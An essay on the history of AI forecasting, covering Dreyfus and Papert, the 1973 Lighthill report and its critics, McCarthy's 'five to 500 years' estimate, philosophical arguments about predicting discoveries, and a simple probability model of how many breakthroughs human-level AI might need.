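### Three things people do that programs did not

To show that AI's progress was not bringing it closer to human intelligence, Dreyfus had to find something people do that programs did not do at all. He proposed three "forms of information processing".

Fringe consciousness is a person's awareness of things outside the centre of attention, such as a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops. Dreyfus found an example in a chess player who had thought aloud for Newell and Simon. The player says, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", before he starts to work through moves. People consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so he could hardly have found the undefended rook by checking every piece against every possible defender.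 Dreyfus asked why, if the player had done this checking unconsciously, he would then switch to a slow, conscious version of the same process. Dreyfus concluded that the player first "zeroed in" on a promising part of the board, guided by cues from all over it, and then "counted out" the possibilities, whereas programs could only count out.

The next form is telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a logic program whose planning stage ignored minor changes, such as turning "F or Q" into "Q or F", until it had found a route using only the major ones. But before the program ran, they had themselves sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential. In Dreyfus's view, that sorting was the part that took insight.

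Ambiguity tolerance means making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean pressed close when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. Dreyfus thought that no list of rules could cover such cases. He gave betting on horses as another example. A bettor can usually decide from the horse's age, jockey and past results, but now and then the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it left them out, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would catch.

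Optimists replied that the brain solves these problems, so it must be following some procedure that a computer could follow too. Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations that describe it, but he denied that this means the brain follows rules. A chemical solution may settle into equilibrium in moments, while a computer would need centuries to calculate the result from the equations, and nobody thinks the liquid is calculating. The brain's success therefore doesn't guarantee that it uses rules a programmer could discover and write down. Nobody knew the equations needed to simulate the brain's chemistry, and Dreyfus thought that even the simplest reaction would take far too long to compute.

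### Four areas and a forecast

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas and said what digital computers could expect to achieve in each.

| Area | Examples | Kind of program | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Decision trees, searching lists | Success |
| II. Non-formal | Riddles, natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None | No success |
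| III. Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Exact procedures or limited search | Success |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs in areas of mathematics that no general procedure can settle | Search cut down by heuristics | Slight success |

He thought the researchers' error was to treat the four areas as points on one scale and to expect success in areas I and III to spread to the others. He gave no dates, but he thought the boundary was near and that significant progress in areas II and IV would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. Until then, he thought, people and digital computers should work together. For example, a chess player who could have a machine count out the possible moves would be a formidable opponent.

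The paper's title refers to the alchemists. They had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and Dreyfus wrote that this success kept them trying to turn lead into gold through several hundred years of failure. But he conceded that "three hundred years later we did get gold from lead", though only after people had abandoned alchemy and begun to work at the level of chemistry, or of the atomic nucleus. If the comparison holds, human-level AI may well be possible, but the existing techniques are the wrong kind. A researcher who accepted this would know to stop using them, but would not know how long the right kind would take to appear.

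### Papert's reply and a game of chess

According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did. One of the few detailed answers came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT. In an angry draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to conflate: that digital computers have a limit somewhere, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond existing programs.

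Papert argued that claiming a limit is useless unless the critic can say where it lies. He accused Dreyfus of basing the charge of stagnation almost entirely on the field's earliest work, including chess programs that had played so few games that they were surely full of bugs. He also thought that Dreyfus had mistaken maturity for stagnation, and he compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while engineers in the 1960s worked on narrower problems and often could do neither. Finally, he objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

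Dreyfus and Papert also disagreed about machines for reading print. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported an estimate that a reliable print reader was five years away. Dreyfus pointed out that the five years had passed with no versatile reader in sight, while the moon project, science fiction in 1959, was well under way. Papert replied that print readers were easy in principle and the only hard part was making them cheaper than typists. The moon project also had about 10,000 times the budget.

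Papert caught Dreyfus in some plain mistakes. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With only five choices at each turn, that would mean

5²⁰ ≈ 95,000,000,000,000

sequences, or about three years of computing for one move at a millionth of a second each. Dreyfus had also said that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, would simply see two equal lines. Papert knew of real programs that made the same error as people.

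Papert's best objection was to Dreyfus's argument that a program could never get started on a sentence, because the meaning of each word depends on the meanings of all the others. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet a schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1. He called Dreyfus's mistake the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot think of it. Anyone who concludes that something is impossible because the methods are missing runs the same risk. Still, the equations are easy because mathematicians worked out long ago how to solve them, and Papert had no comparable method for language.

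Papert also arranged a chess game between Dreyfus and a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", but in 1967 the program beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with that phrase as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. This is a fair defence of the sentence, but a weaker defence of his table, which forecast little progress at chess, because the standard of play had improved so much within two years.

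Papert listed four kinds of barrier to building an intelligent robot: things that no finite machine can do, gaps in theory, shortage of money and shortage of talented people. He put Dreyfus at one extreme, for seeing an absolute barrier. He put the "romantic" researchers at the other, because they saw only a gap in theory and expected intelligence to emerge from machines that had random connections or organised themselves. Papert himself thought that intelligence requires a very large amount of knowledge, so money and people would matter most. He was right that it would take a great deal of both. But the romantics were closer to the technique that eventually worked, since a modern neural network starts with random connection strengths, which training then adjusts.

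### What digital computers did next

Dreyfus's forecasts for areas II and IV failed. Ordinary digital computers now beat every human player at chess and Go, translate, recognise faces, answer riddles and hold open-ended conversations. In 2026, an AI running on such machines helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. The methods behind these successes differ, and some damage his argument more than others.

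The strongest evidence against Dreyfus comes from chess, where Deep Blue won in 1997 largely by counting out possible moves, a method he thought could not be enough. He had noticed, though, that programs without human-like rules of thumb tended to do better than programs with them. For example, the logician Hao Wang's program, which had no heuristics, proved 52 theorems in under five minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon had tested the Logic Theorist on the same 52, and it proved 38.

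Computers mastered Go by a different method. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and a search to work through the consequences. Dreyfus wrote in his table that people play such games by "global intuition and detailed counting out", which is a good description of AlphaGo's design. He identified the right ingredients but wrongly thought that a digital computer could supply only one of them.

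Today's translation systems and chatbots are neural networks too, trained on vast amounts of text. They choose the right sense of "pen" in Little John's story without having been given the sizes of toy boxes. The surrounding words, which Weaver had proposed using, turned out to be enough for a program that had already learned from billions of other words. One of Bar-Hillel's lesser-known warnings has held up better than his proof. He told translation groups not to let a machine choose words by their frequency, because the result would be poor translation "in a misleading and soothing disguise", with errors that readers could not spot in such smooth prose. Modern systems use statistical patterns far subtler than word counts and make far fewer errors, but the remaining errors still appear in fluent prose.

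Selfridge and Neisser, who worked in the field, diagnosed the problem with pattern recognition better than Dreyfus did. They said the missing technique was a way for programs to generate their own features. Dreyfus thought even this was too optimistic, because he doubted that people recognise things by checking features at all. Modern networks learn their own features from examples, and this ability is a large part of what the programs of the 1960s lacked.

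### Hardware or a style of programming?

Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's paper to be poor. After reading it, he judged its criticisms of 1960s AI "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", though he admits he can't know how it would have struck him without fifty years of hindsight. He counts Armstrong and colleagues among those who think Dreyfus was right on many points, overstated some of them and took an unhelpful tone. Pamela McCorduck's history of the field gave him the opposite impression, that Dreyfus was badly misinformed and researchers were right to ignore him.

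Much of this disagreement is about what Dreyfus meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser reads the term as loose shorthand for a digital computer running symbolic AI. On that reading, Dreyfus did well, except on chess. Researchers spent decades trying to write down the rules of language and everyday perception, and the systems that finally handled both did not use such rules.

But Dreyfus was often talking about hardware. He wrote that machines able to handle area II "could not be digital computers", and he looked forward in the long run to "non-digital automata". In a 1967 paper that Papert quotes, he said that a digital computer could not produce intelligent behaviour, but that he was not claiming this about computers in general. On this reading he was wrong, because today's neural networks run on digital chips.

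Dreyfus moved from one meaning to the other because he considered only two ways to make a digital computer behave intelligently. Programmers could write down the rules that people follow, or they could solve the equations of the brain's chemistry. He had good reasons to doubt both, so he concluded that the machine would have to change. A trained neural network is a third way. The computer does arithmetic on the connection strengths in discrete steps, like those Dreyfus attacked, but no step corresponds to a rule about pens or playpens, and no programmer had to think of one. His own example of the chemical solution allows for this, since there too a digital calculation reproduces a process that follows no rules of its own. Rosenblatt had described a small network of this kind in 1958, but it could do so little that it hardly looked like an answer.

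Dreyfus was therefore right that most of the techniques of 1965 were inadequate, but wrong about what the machines could eventually do. Even where he was right, he gave his readers little help in predicting when progress would come. Someone who believed him in 1965 would have known not to expect a Go champion from better heuristics, but could not have said whether the wait would be ten years, the three hundred of his own example, or the roughly fifty it turned out to be.

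## Could an outside reviewer judge the field in 1973?

By the mid-1960s governments had spent enough on AI to start asking whether it was working. The United States began with machine translation, appointing seven scientists in 1964 to the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky whether he would live to see a machine read print. Two years later the committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and favoured basic research on language and tools to help human translators, which was close to what Bar-Hillel had wanted. The government then drastically cut its funding for machine translation.

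ALPAC could compare machine and human translations on quality and cost. Nobody had such a test for AI as a whole when Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, ordered a review of the field in 1971. The council chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who was famous for his work on fluid flow but had never worked on AI.

### Two months of reading

The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The main British groups were at Sussex and Edinburgh, and Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most researchers in the United States used. Members of Edinburgh's department were also quarrelling. Its director, Donald Michie, had attracted two prominent Cambridge scientists in 1967, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins (Bushell, 2025, *Brain boxes*). Gregory left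 in 1970, and the others fell out over administrative work and computer time.

Lighthill promised only to describe how AI appeared to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He later claimed expenses for 39 full days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40, according to a claim Agar (2020) found among his papers and describes in *What is science for?* He finished in July 1972. The council published his survey early in 1973 with comments by four other scientists, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reprints them all.

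Lighthill named about fifty people whose writings or advice he had used. Michie complained that Lighthill had listed McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans only because he had read their work, and had never asked for their opinions. This omission was serious because the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Michie also complained that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot.

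### Automation, brains and the bridge between them

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, "advanced automation", covered machines meant to replace people in particular jobs, such as reading typed characters or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system, which biologists and psychologists could test against their data. Lighthill thought both had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped.

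Category B covered the rest of the field, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job. Chess programs and programs that stacked imaginary blocks both counted. Under this definition, work in category B had no purpose of its own. Only the ideas it contributed to A and C could justify it, and Lighthill thought there had been too few of these to hold the field together.

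He also argued from experience that programs in categories A and B had succeeded only when programmers put in a large amount of human knowledge about the particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which listed the molecules that could have produced a given set of laboratory measurements, and worked because its developers had studied the chemistry in great detail. In chess, the computer supplied speed, but people had to supply the formula for scoring a position. Programs meant to solve every kind of problem had always done badly on actual problems. If this pattern held, somebody would have to write knowledge about everything into a general-purpose machine.

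A machine that learned for itself would escape this requirement, but Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion stood in the way. He defined it as the growth in the number of ways to group the items in a store of knowledge as the store gets bigger. A store of n items contains 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty one. Ten items give

2¹⁰ = 1,024

groups, and a hundred give

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1,270,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000.

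Lighthill used the same obstacle to explain the disappointments in theorem proving, speech recognition and conversation.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to programs that have to search through the groups. A neural network can learn by adjusting its connection strengths, without listing the groups. The combinatorial explosion was therefore a good reason to doubt the search programs of 1972, but it did not show that every method of learning would fail.

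Lighthill tested his view on the most impressive program of the day, which Terry Winograd had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table, moved them on request, and questioned orders that were impossible or ambiguous. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had restored their optimism. He called it deeply original, but noted that a large computer could barely keep up a slow conversation about a handful of blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the program from being extended to a much wider range of subjects. He was right about this program, since nobody extended its methods to ordinary conversation.

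### What became of his verdicts

Lighthill gave his opinion on many separate tasks, and machines have since overtaken most of what he wrote about them.

| Task | Lighthill's verdict in 1972 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | By the end of the 1990s a neural network was reading more than 10% of American cheques |
| Recognising speech | Worked only for a very limited vocabulary; the money spent on ordinary speech was "wholly wasted" | A program handled about 1,000 words in 1976; dictation software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997 |
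| Translation | Poor prospects for a program versatile enough to be worth selling | Rough translation was free on the web by the late 1990s; neural networks made it fluent from about 2016 |
| Chess | Good club standard; masters win easily | A machine reached master level in 1983 and beat the world champion in 1997 |
| A general-purpose program | "As remote as ever" | Large language models could attempt most kinds of written task by the early 2020s |

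Most of these were fair descriptions of the field in 1972. Lighthill was more pessimistic about robots that coordinate hand and eye. He saw "negligible hope" of their approaching human skill, and progress there has been slower than in the areas above. He was too harsh about speech, where within four years researchers had passed the limit he described.

His one dated forecast about general intelligence was right. He reported, and evidently shared, a view that nobody should expect the twentieth century to produce a general system that could organise a large store of knowledge for itself. He refused to speculate about later developments because he considered them too uncertain to influence decisions. He was also right that the 1970s were the wrong decade to begin work on teaching machines that would converse with pupils.

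Lighthill was less accurate about where progress would come from. He expected AI to break up over the next 25 years as each kind of application joined the science or industry it served. In 1986 he told an interviewer that the field had developed "very much as I forecast", with some justification, since researchers in speech, vision and language had largely gone separate ways. But from about 2012 neural networks took over in all of these areas, and in 2017 a program called AlphaZero used one to teach itself chess from the rules alone. One general method, given enough examples, did better than the specialised knowledge that Lighthill thought indispensable.

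Lighthill knew about neural networks. He put them in category C, as models of the brain, and saw possible value in studying how they might classify things and generalise from examples. So the technique that eventually mattered was in a category he wanted to support, but neither he nor any of the four scientists who commented on his survey suggested that anyone might build a general-purpose machine with it.

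### Old forecasts against new ones

While Lighthill was writing, "able and respected scientists" sent him predictions that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill replied that anyone who reads such predictions should check how earlier ones had turned out. Researchers had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes, and most now admitted to disappointment.

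Forecasters now call this the outside view, which means predicting from how often similar past efforts succeeded rather than from the details of the case. It served Lighthill well here, because both dates his correspondents gave him passed without the machines. But the failed early forecasts showed only that forecasters had been too optimistic. Lighthill could not infer from them how long the wait would be, or whether the research was worth funding in the meantime.

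Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex and the first of the commentators, objected to this last point. He thought wild forecasts had no bearing on the merit of what researchers had achieved. He wrote that it would have been remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in 25 years what evolution took a million years to produce.

### The replies printed with the report

Sutherland accepted the three categories but said that B should stand for "basic" research. It aimed to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were useful or used by any animal. He argued that most of AI's new ideas and programming languages had come from this work, so A and C would suffer without it. Landing an aeroplane automatically takes a radio beam and a fairly simple control system, and an engineer learns nothing about how a pilot thinks by building that system.

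Sutherland also defended work on real robots, arguing that a programmer who types in a description of a scene has already interpreted most of it for the machine. Researchers discovered how messy ordinary images are only when they connected machines to cameras and found that some edges were missing and some shadows looked like edges. Lighthill had speculated that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

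Sutherland wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics to deal with it. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever cope with a large store of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know. But he admitted that "no solution is in sight" to the problem of making a program invent its own heuristics. He and Lighthill therefore agreed about what was missing. Sutherland thought this was a reason to continue, since nobody could prove that the search for a solution would fail.

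Sutherland judged British research to be about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million, because there were too few good people to spend it on. He wanted to send young researchers to the United States and to buy a PDP-10 so that they could continue their work when they returned.

Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He thought that AI researchers took credit for ideas that others, including machine translation researchers, had discovered first. He called machine translation a technological failure but not an intellectual one. He was not sure that there was any field between studying people and building useful machines, unless it was making machines do "complicated and useless things". But he thought that AI's activities were too varied for a single policy, and that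 ending funding for all of them would be as disastrous as giving them all privileged access to money.

Longuet-Higgins argued that AI was valuable mainly for what it revealed about the human mind, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for the study of human thought and perception. But he also expressed sympathy with Sutherland's idea of basic research, and thought that feats as different as discovering a theorem and reading an aunt's handwriting might draw on the same general skill. His comment is therefore more mixed than Bushell suggests in placing him firmly on Lighthill's side. He predicted that for some time the best work would express theories of the mind as programs rather than come from mathematical models of the brain.

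Michie compared experimental robots to wind tunnels. Aerodynamics connects aircraft design with the study of birds, and wind tunnels are only a means of testing it. He thought AI likewise needed a theory of intelligence, and that robots were a way to test ideas about it. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) described the field's scientific goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found". He admitted in his reply to Lighthill that this science was still "at a primitive stage". He wanted researchers to choose their own problems, and thought the council should judge them by whether they advanced the art of programming, which would have left an outsider very little to decide.

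Agar found Michie's attack on Lighthill's three categories ironic. In the mid-1960s Michie had drawn the field for the council as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge with a question mark between them. Lighthill's categories are so similar that Agar thinks they must have come from Michie's drawing, directly or indirectly.

### The debate at the Royal Institution

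Lighthill defended his view against Michie, Gregory and McCarthy before an invited audience at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973 (AIAI, University of Edinburgh, *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution*). The BBC broadcast the debate in its series *Controversy*. The BBC's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers.

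McCarthy wrote in his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), that he needed only to establish that there are real questions about how intelligence works and that experiments could help answer them. A Soviet colleague had called chess the fruit fly of AI because it is a simple case that researchers can study quickly, and McCarthy planned to ask whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants. He also noted that it might be more useful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist review AI than to psychoanalyse people who build robots.

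The television broadcast left out an exchange about turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled saying that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it, and Lighthill replying that it was time to give up on turbulence too. This account may be inaccurate, since McCarthy gave it 17 years later and misdated the debate. In a letter to the BBC's producer soon after the broadcast, McCarthy (1974) gave a milder version, in which Lighthill had said that hydrodynamics was "to some extent played out". McCarthy thought the editing was fair on the whole but regretted this cut. Viewers who knew some physics could have judged Lighthill's pessimism about AI by comparing it with his pessimism about his own subject.

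### McCarthy's review

McCarthy gave the fullest reply in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, regardless of who or what solves them. A chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors. Someone who does not recognise this study as a subject will see the experiments only as toys.

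McCarthy used Lighthill's remarks on chess to illustrate what experiments can teach. Lighthill had assumed, as the first chess programmers did, that a program's skill lies mainly in its formula for scoring positions. The programmers later found that programs usually lose because they fail to examine the right line of play. McCarthy also responded to Lighthill's praise for conventional automatic landing systems, which rely on radio signals and a clear, straight runway. To land on a dirt strip with no radio and perhaps cows on it, a machine would have to see, and conventional engineering had no method for that.

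Lighthill had been disappointed that chess programs played only as well as an experienced amateur. McCarthy answered that if they were no better by 1978, he would lose a £250 bet and be disappointed but not very surprised. He expected that programs would need to recognise general patterns on the board to play at master level. He did not see "how to set a date" by which failure to solve this problem would make the whole field a disappointment.

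McCarthy lost the bet in 1978, when his opponent, the Scottish chess master David Levy, beat the best program of the time in a match, though the program won one game. Five years later Belle, a Bell Labs machine, reached master level by very fast search on custom hardware, without the pattern recognition that McCarthy had thought necessary. So a leading expert had also misjudged what chess required.

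McCarthy's refusal to set a date is reasonable if the missing idea could come at any time. But it left the council, which had to make funding decisions every year, with no way to tell slow progress from failure. The bet was a better answer because it set a date for a specific achievement. A series of such bets could have shown whether the field was doing better or worse than its members expected, without anyone having to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

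McCarthy admitted several faults in the field. Many researchers made a computer do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked or what it showed about intelligence. He called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. Others worked only on ideas that suited existing mathematics. Occasionally somebody invented a general scheme, such as the General Problem Solver, and predicted what it would achieve by a certain date. McCarthy thought one of these schemes would probably prove adequate eventually, but wished their inventors would be more guarded. He rated the field as only moderately successful, progressing faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical sciences.

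Lighthill also reported that most AI researchers wanted better ways to represent knowledge before they tried to make machines acquire it for themselves. This turned out to be the wrong order, since modern neural networks form their own representations as they learn. So the specialists were little better informed on this point than Lighthill, who had spent two months reading about the field.

### The money, and what the report was for

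The survey badly damaged AI in Britain. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade, and Bushell writes that money for basic research quickly dried up. Eleven American researchers signed a letter of protest to the council's chairman in May 1973. Work continued on a smaller scale until a meeting in September 1982 led to new money under the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for advanced computing. Needham, who had agreed with Lighthill in 1973, was by then one of two advisers recommending that the council strengthen AI at Edinburgh.

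Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974. One of his doctoral students in those years was Geoffrey Hinton, who later did as much as anyone to make neural networks work. Hinton had trouble finding money in Britain and built his career mostly in North America. McCarthy doubted that the report had done much harm except to Britain's competitive position. He thought American research suffered more from a law of the early 1970s that limited Defense Department funding to work of direct military relevance.

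In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by letting the university reorganise while Michie moved to the sidelines. Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

Agar's own explanation has less to do with AI than with Lighthill, who he argues believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. In the early 1950s, for example, Lighthill waited 16 months to publish an important paper on the noise made by moving air so that he could rewrite it for the engineers who designed aircraft engines. Agar also found that the council had given this supposedly independent review a "preliminary steer". If Agar is right about Lighthill's principle, Lighthill was bound to find category B pointless even before he read about it, because it had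 no practical or biological problem to solve.

Lighthill's principle was reasonable, and practical work on reading cheques and recognising speech did a lot to develop neural networks. But it is a general view about how to do science, and he could have held it without knowing anything about computers. His reading gave him evidence that the programs of 1972 were weak, which few of his critics disputed. His view on whether to fund a search for better ones depended mostly on what he already believed about research.

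## If new ideas are needed, can anyone say when they will come?

McCarthy would not set a date when he replied to Lighthill, and for at least 35 years he maintained that nobody could set one for human-level AI. His reason in 2007 took one sentence. With the step he left unstated, the argument is:

1. Human-level AI requires fundamental ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. Nobody can predict when someone will have an idea like that.
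3. Therefore nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

Not everyone agreed that AI research still lacked ideas needed for strong AI. McCarthy mentioned a few people who thought programmers could reach the goal by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast collections of facts. The separate question of whether anyone can predict when an idea will come applies to discovery in general, and philosophers have discussed it without mentioning AI.

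In a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy judged that machine vision good enough for factories, cars or military use was probably "within development range", so a planned programme could reasonably aim at it. But he thought nobody understood human-level intelligence well enough to plan a programme with a substantial chance of producing it by a given time. He thought the problem was about as hard as using DNA to design an artificial animal that had specified features and bred true.

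### Where "five to 500 years" came from

McCarthy's best-known remarks on timing are that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years, and that it needed 1.7 Einsteins. Muehlhauser traced both to a 1977 article, the earliest printed source he could find. McCarthy said there that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs", and he put the requirements at 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, the huge American programme that built the atomic bomb. He added that the Einsteins had to come first, so money would help only after somebody had made the discoveries.

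Guillén Torres quotes a longer version in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, which adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. He dates it to 1978 and presents it as McCarthy's resigned admission that he had to give up his original idea of AI. This is probably a misreading. McCarthy had been giving the range of five to 500 years in unpublished writing since at least 1972, and he was still setting out research problems for human-level AI in 2004. In 1972 he explained the range by saying that researchers had not yet identified all the main problems. One stroke of genius might leave only a few years of work, or many discoveries might be needed, one after another.

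McCarthy gave a more specific estimate in a Stanford press release by Blakeslee (1977). A New Jersey company, Quasar Industries, was touring shopping centres with a talking household robot that it promised to sell for $4,000 within two years. Investigators from Carnegie-Mellon University noticed that a man nearby muttered into his hand whenever the robot spoke. When asked how far away a real robot of this kind was, McCarthy said he tended to hedge by answering five to 500 years, then added, "If you ask me to center it, I would say 40 years."

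Although McCarthy said that nobody could predict the date, he gave a middle estimate, which came to 2017. The estimate was for an intelligent household robot, a narrower goal than human-level AI, though he thought it would need common sense. Nobody was selling such a robot in 2017. In lecture slides 27 years after the press release, McCarthy (2004) answered the question about human-level AI with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years," the same range he had given in 1972.

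### Popper, MacIntyre and Deutsch

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief, which he found in Marxism and elsewhere, that history follows laws that let people predict its course. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". It follows that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

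Popper supported the point about knowledge by imagining a scientist, or a calculating machine, that tries to predict its own future results. To predict a result in full, it would have to work the result out, so it would already have it. He still thought some forecasts about society were possible, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under stated conditions.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that the description has already invented the wheel, so the prediction is wrong. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that rests on a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to include the concept.

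The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, applied similar ideas to AI in a 2012 essay, *Creative Blocks*. He first argued that human-level AI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes, and a brain is a physical object. But he held that people are special because they create new explanations, and that nobody knew how they do it. Programmers could not write a program for something they could not specify. He concluded that AI needed a breakthrough in philosophy, and he compared expecting AI without one to expecting skyscrapers to fly if people built them tall enough.

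Deutsch wrote that work on general intelligence had made no progress in six decades, but he did not conclude that it was far off. He thought it plausible that only one idea was missing, although it would have to be among the best ideas anyone had ever had.

Deutsch's claim that understanding must come first looks weaker now than it did when his essay appeared in the autumn of 2012, as a neural network was winning the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. Since then researchers have trained networks that converse, write programs and prove hard theorems, without a theory of how people create explanations and often without knowing how the networks do it. Researchers got much further without the philosophy than his essay suggested they would, though Deutsch could reply that none of this is the creativity he meant.

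### Predicting an idea and predicting its date

MacIntyre's forecaster cannot predict the wheel without describing it, and describing it amounts to inventing it. But the forecaster could predict that somebody would soon find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. Making that prediction doesn't require inventing anything, because it specifies a task but no method. It is still a real prediction, since it could turn out to be wrong within the next ten years.

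Forecasts of human-level AI are of this kind. They describe what a machine will be able to do but not how it will work. Popper's argument does not rule them out either, because a scientist who cannot say what will be discovered tomorrow may still have some idea of how likely a discovery is. Patent offices, for example, decide how many examiners to hire by forecasting how many applications will arrive next year, although they cannot describe the inventions.

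McCarthy's defenders could answer that patents number in the hundreds of thousands, so their total is fairly steady from year to year, while people will invent human-level AI only once. This is a good objection to naming an exact year and a reason to spread the probability over many years. But some probabilities are still better than others. For example, McCarthy could have explained why a 99% chance of human-level AI by the end of 1973 would have been too high.

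"Nobody can predict the date" can mean that nobody can name the year, give a narrow range, or justify any probability at all. McCarthy's estimate of 40 years makes sense only if he thought rough probabilities were possible. Armstrong and Sotala take a similar view in a paper on AI forecasting. They see "strong theoretical grounds" for expecting forecasts of AI's date to be poor, but they also propose ways to judge and improve them, which would be pointless if forecasting were impossible.

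The strict version gives pessimists no support either, since "not in this century" is also a prediction about ideas that nobody has had.

### Counting breakthroughs

A simple model makes it possible to work out what missing ideas do to a forecast. Suppose that human-level AI requires k breakthroughs, and that work on each can start only when the one before is complete. Suppose also that each takes ten years on average, with the same chance of arriving at any time. Over t years, researchers would then make m = t/10 breakthroughs on average if there were always another to find. The chance that all k arrive within t years is

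1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The part after the minus sign is the chance of falling short, with no breakthroughs, or only one, and so on up to k − 1. For three breakthroughs in 20 years, m is 2 and the sum is

1 − 0.1353 × (1 + 2 + 2) = 0.323,

or about 32%. Here are the chances for other numbers of breakthroughs and other periods.

| Breakthroughs required | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
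|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 56% |
| Unknown, with 1 to 5 equally likely | 20% | 40% | 82% |

A forecaster who is sure that only one idea is missing should expect success within 20 years, while one who is sure that five are missing should expect failure in that time, even if they agree about all the laboratory results and the pace of research. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists could therefore come from different guesses about how many ideas were missing, and neither side usually stated its guess.

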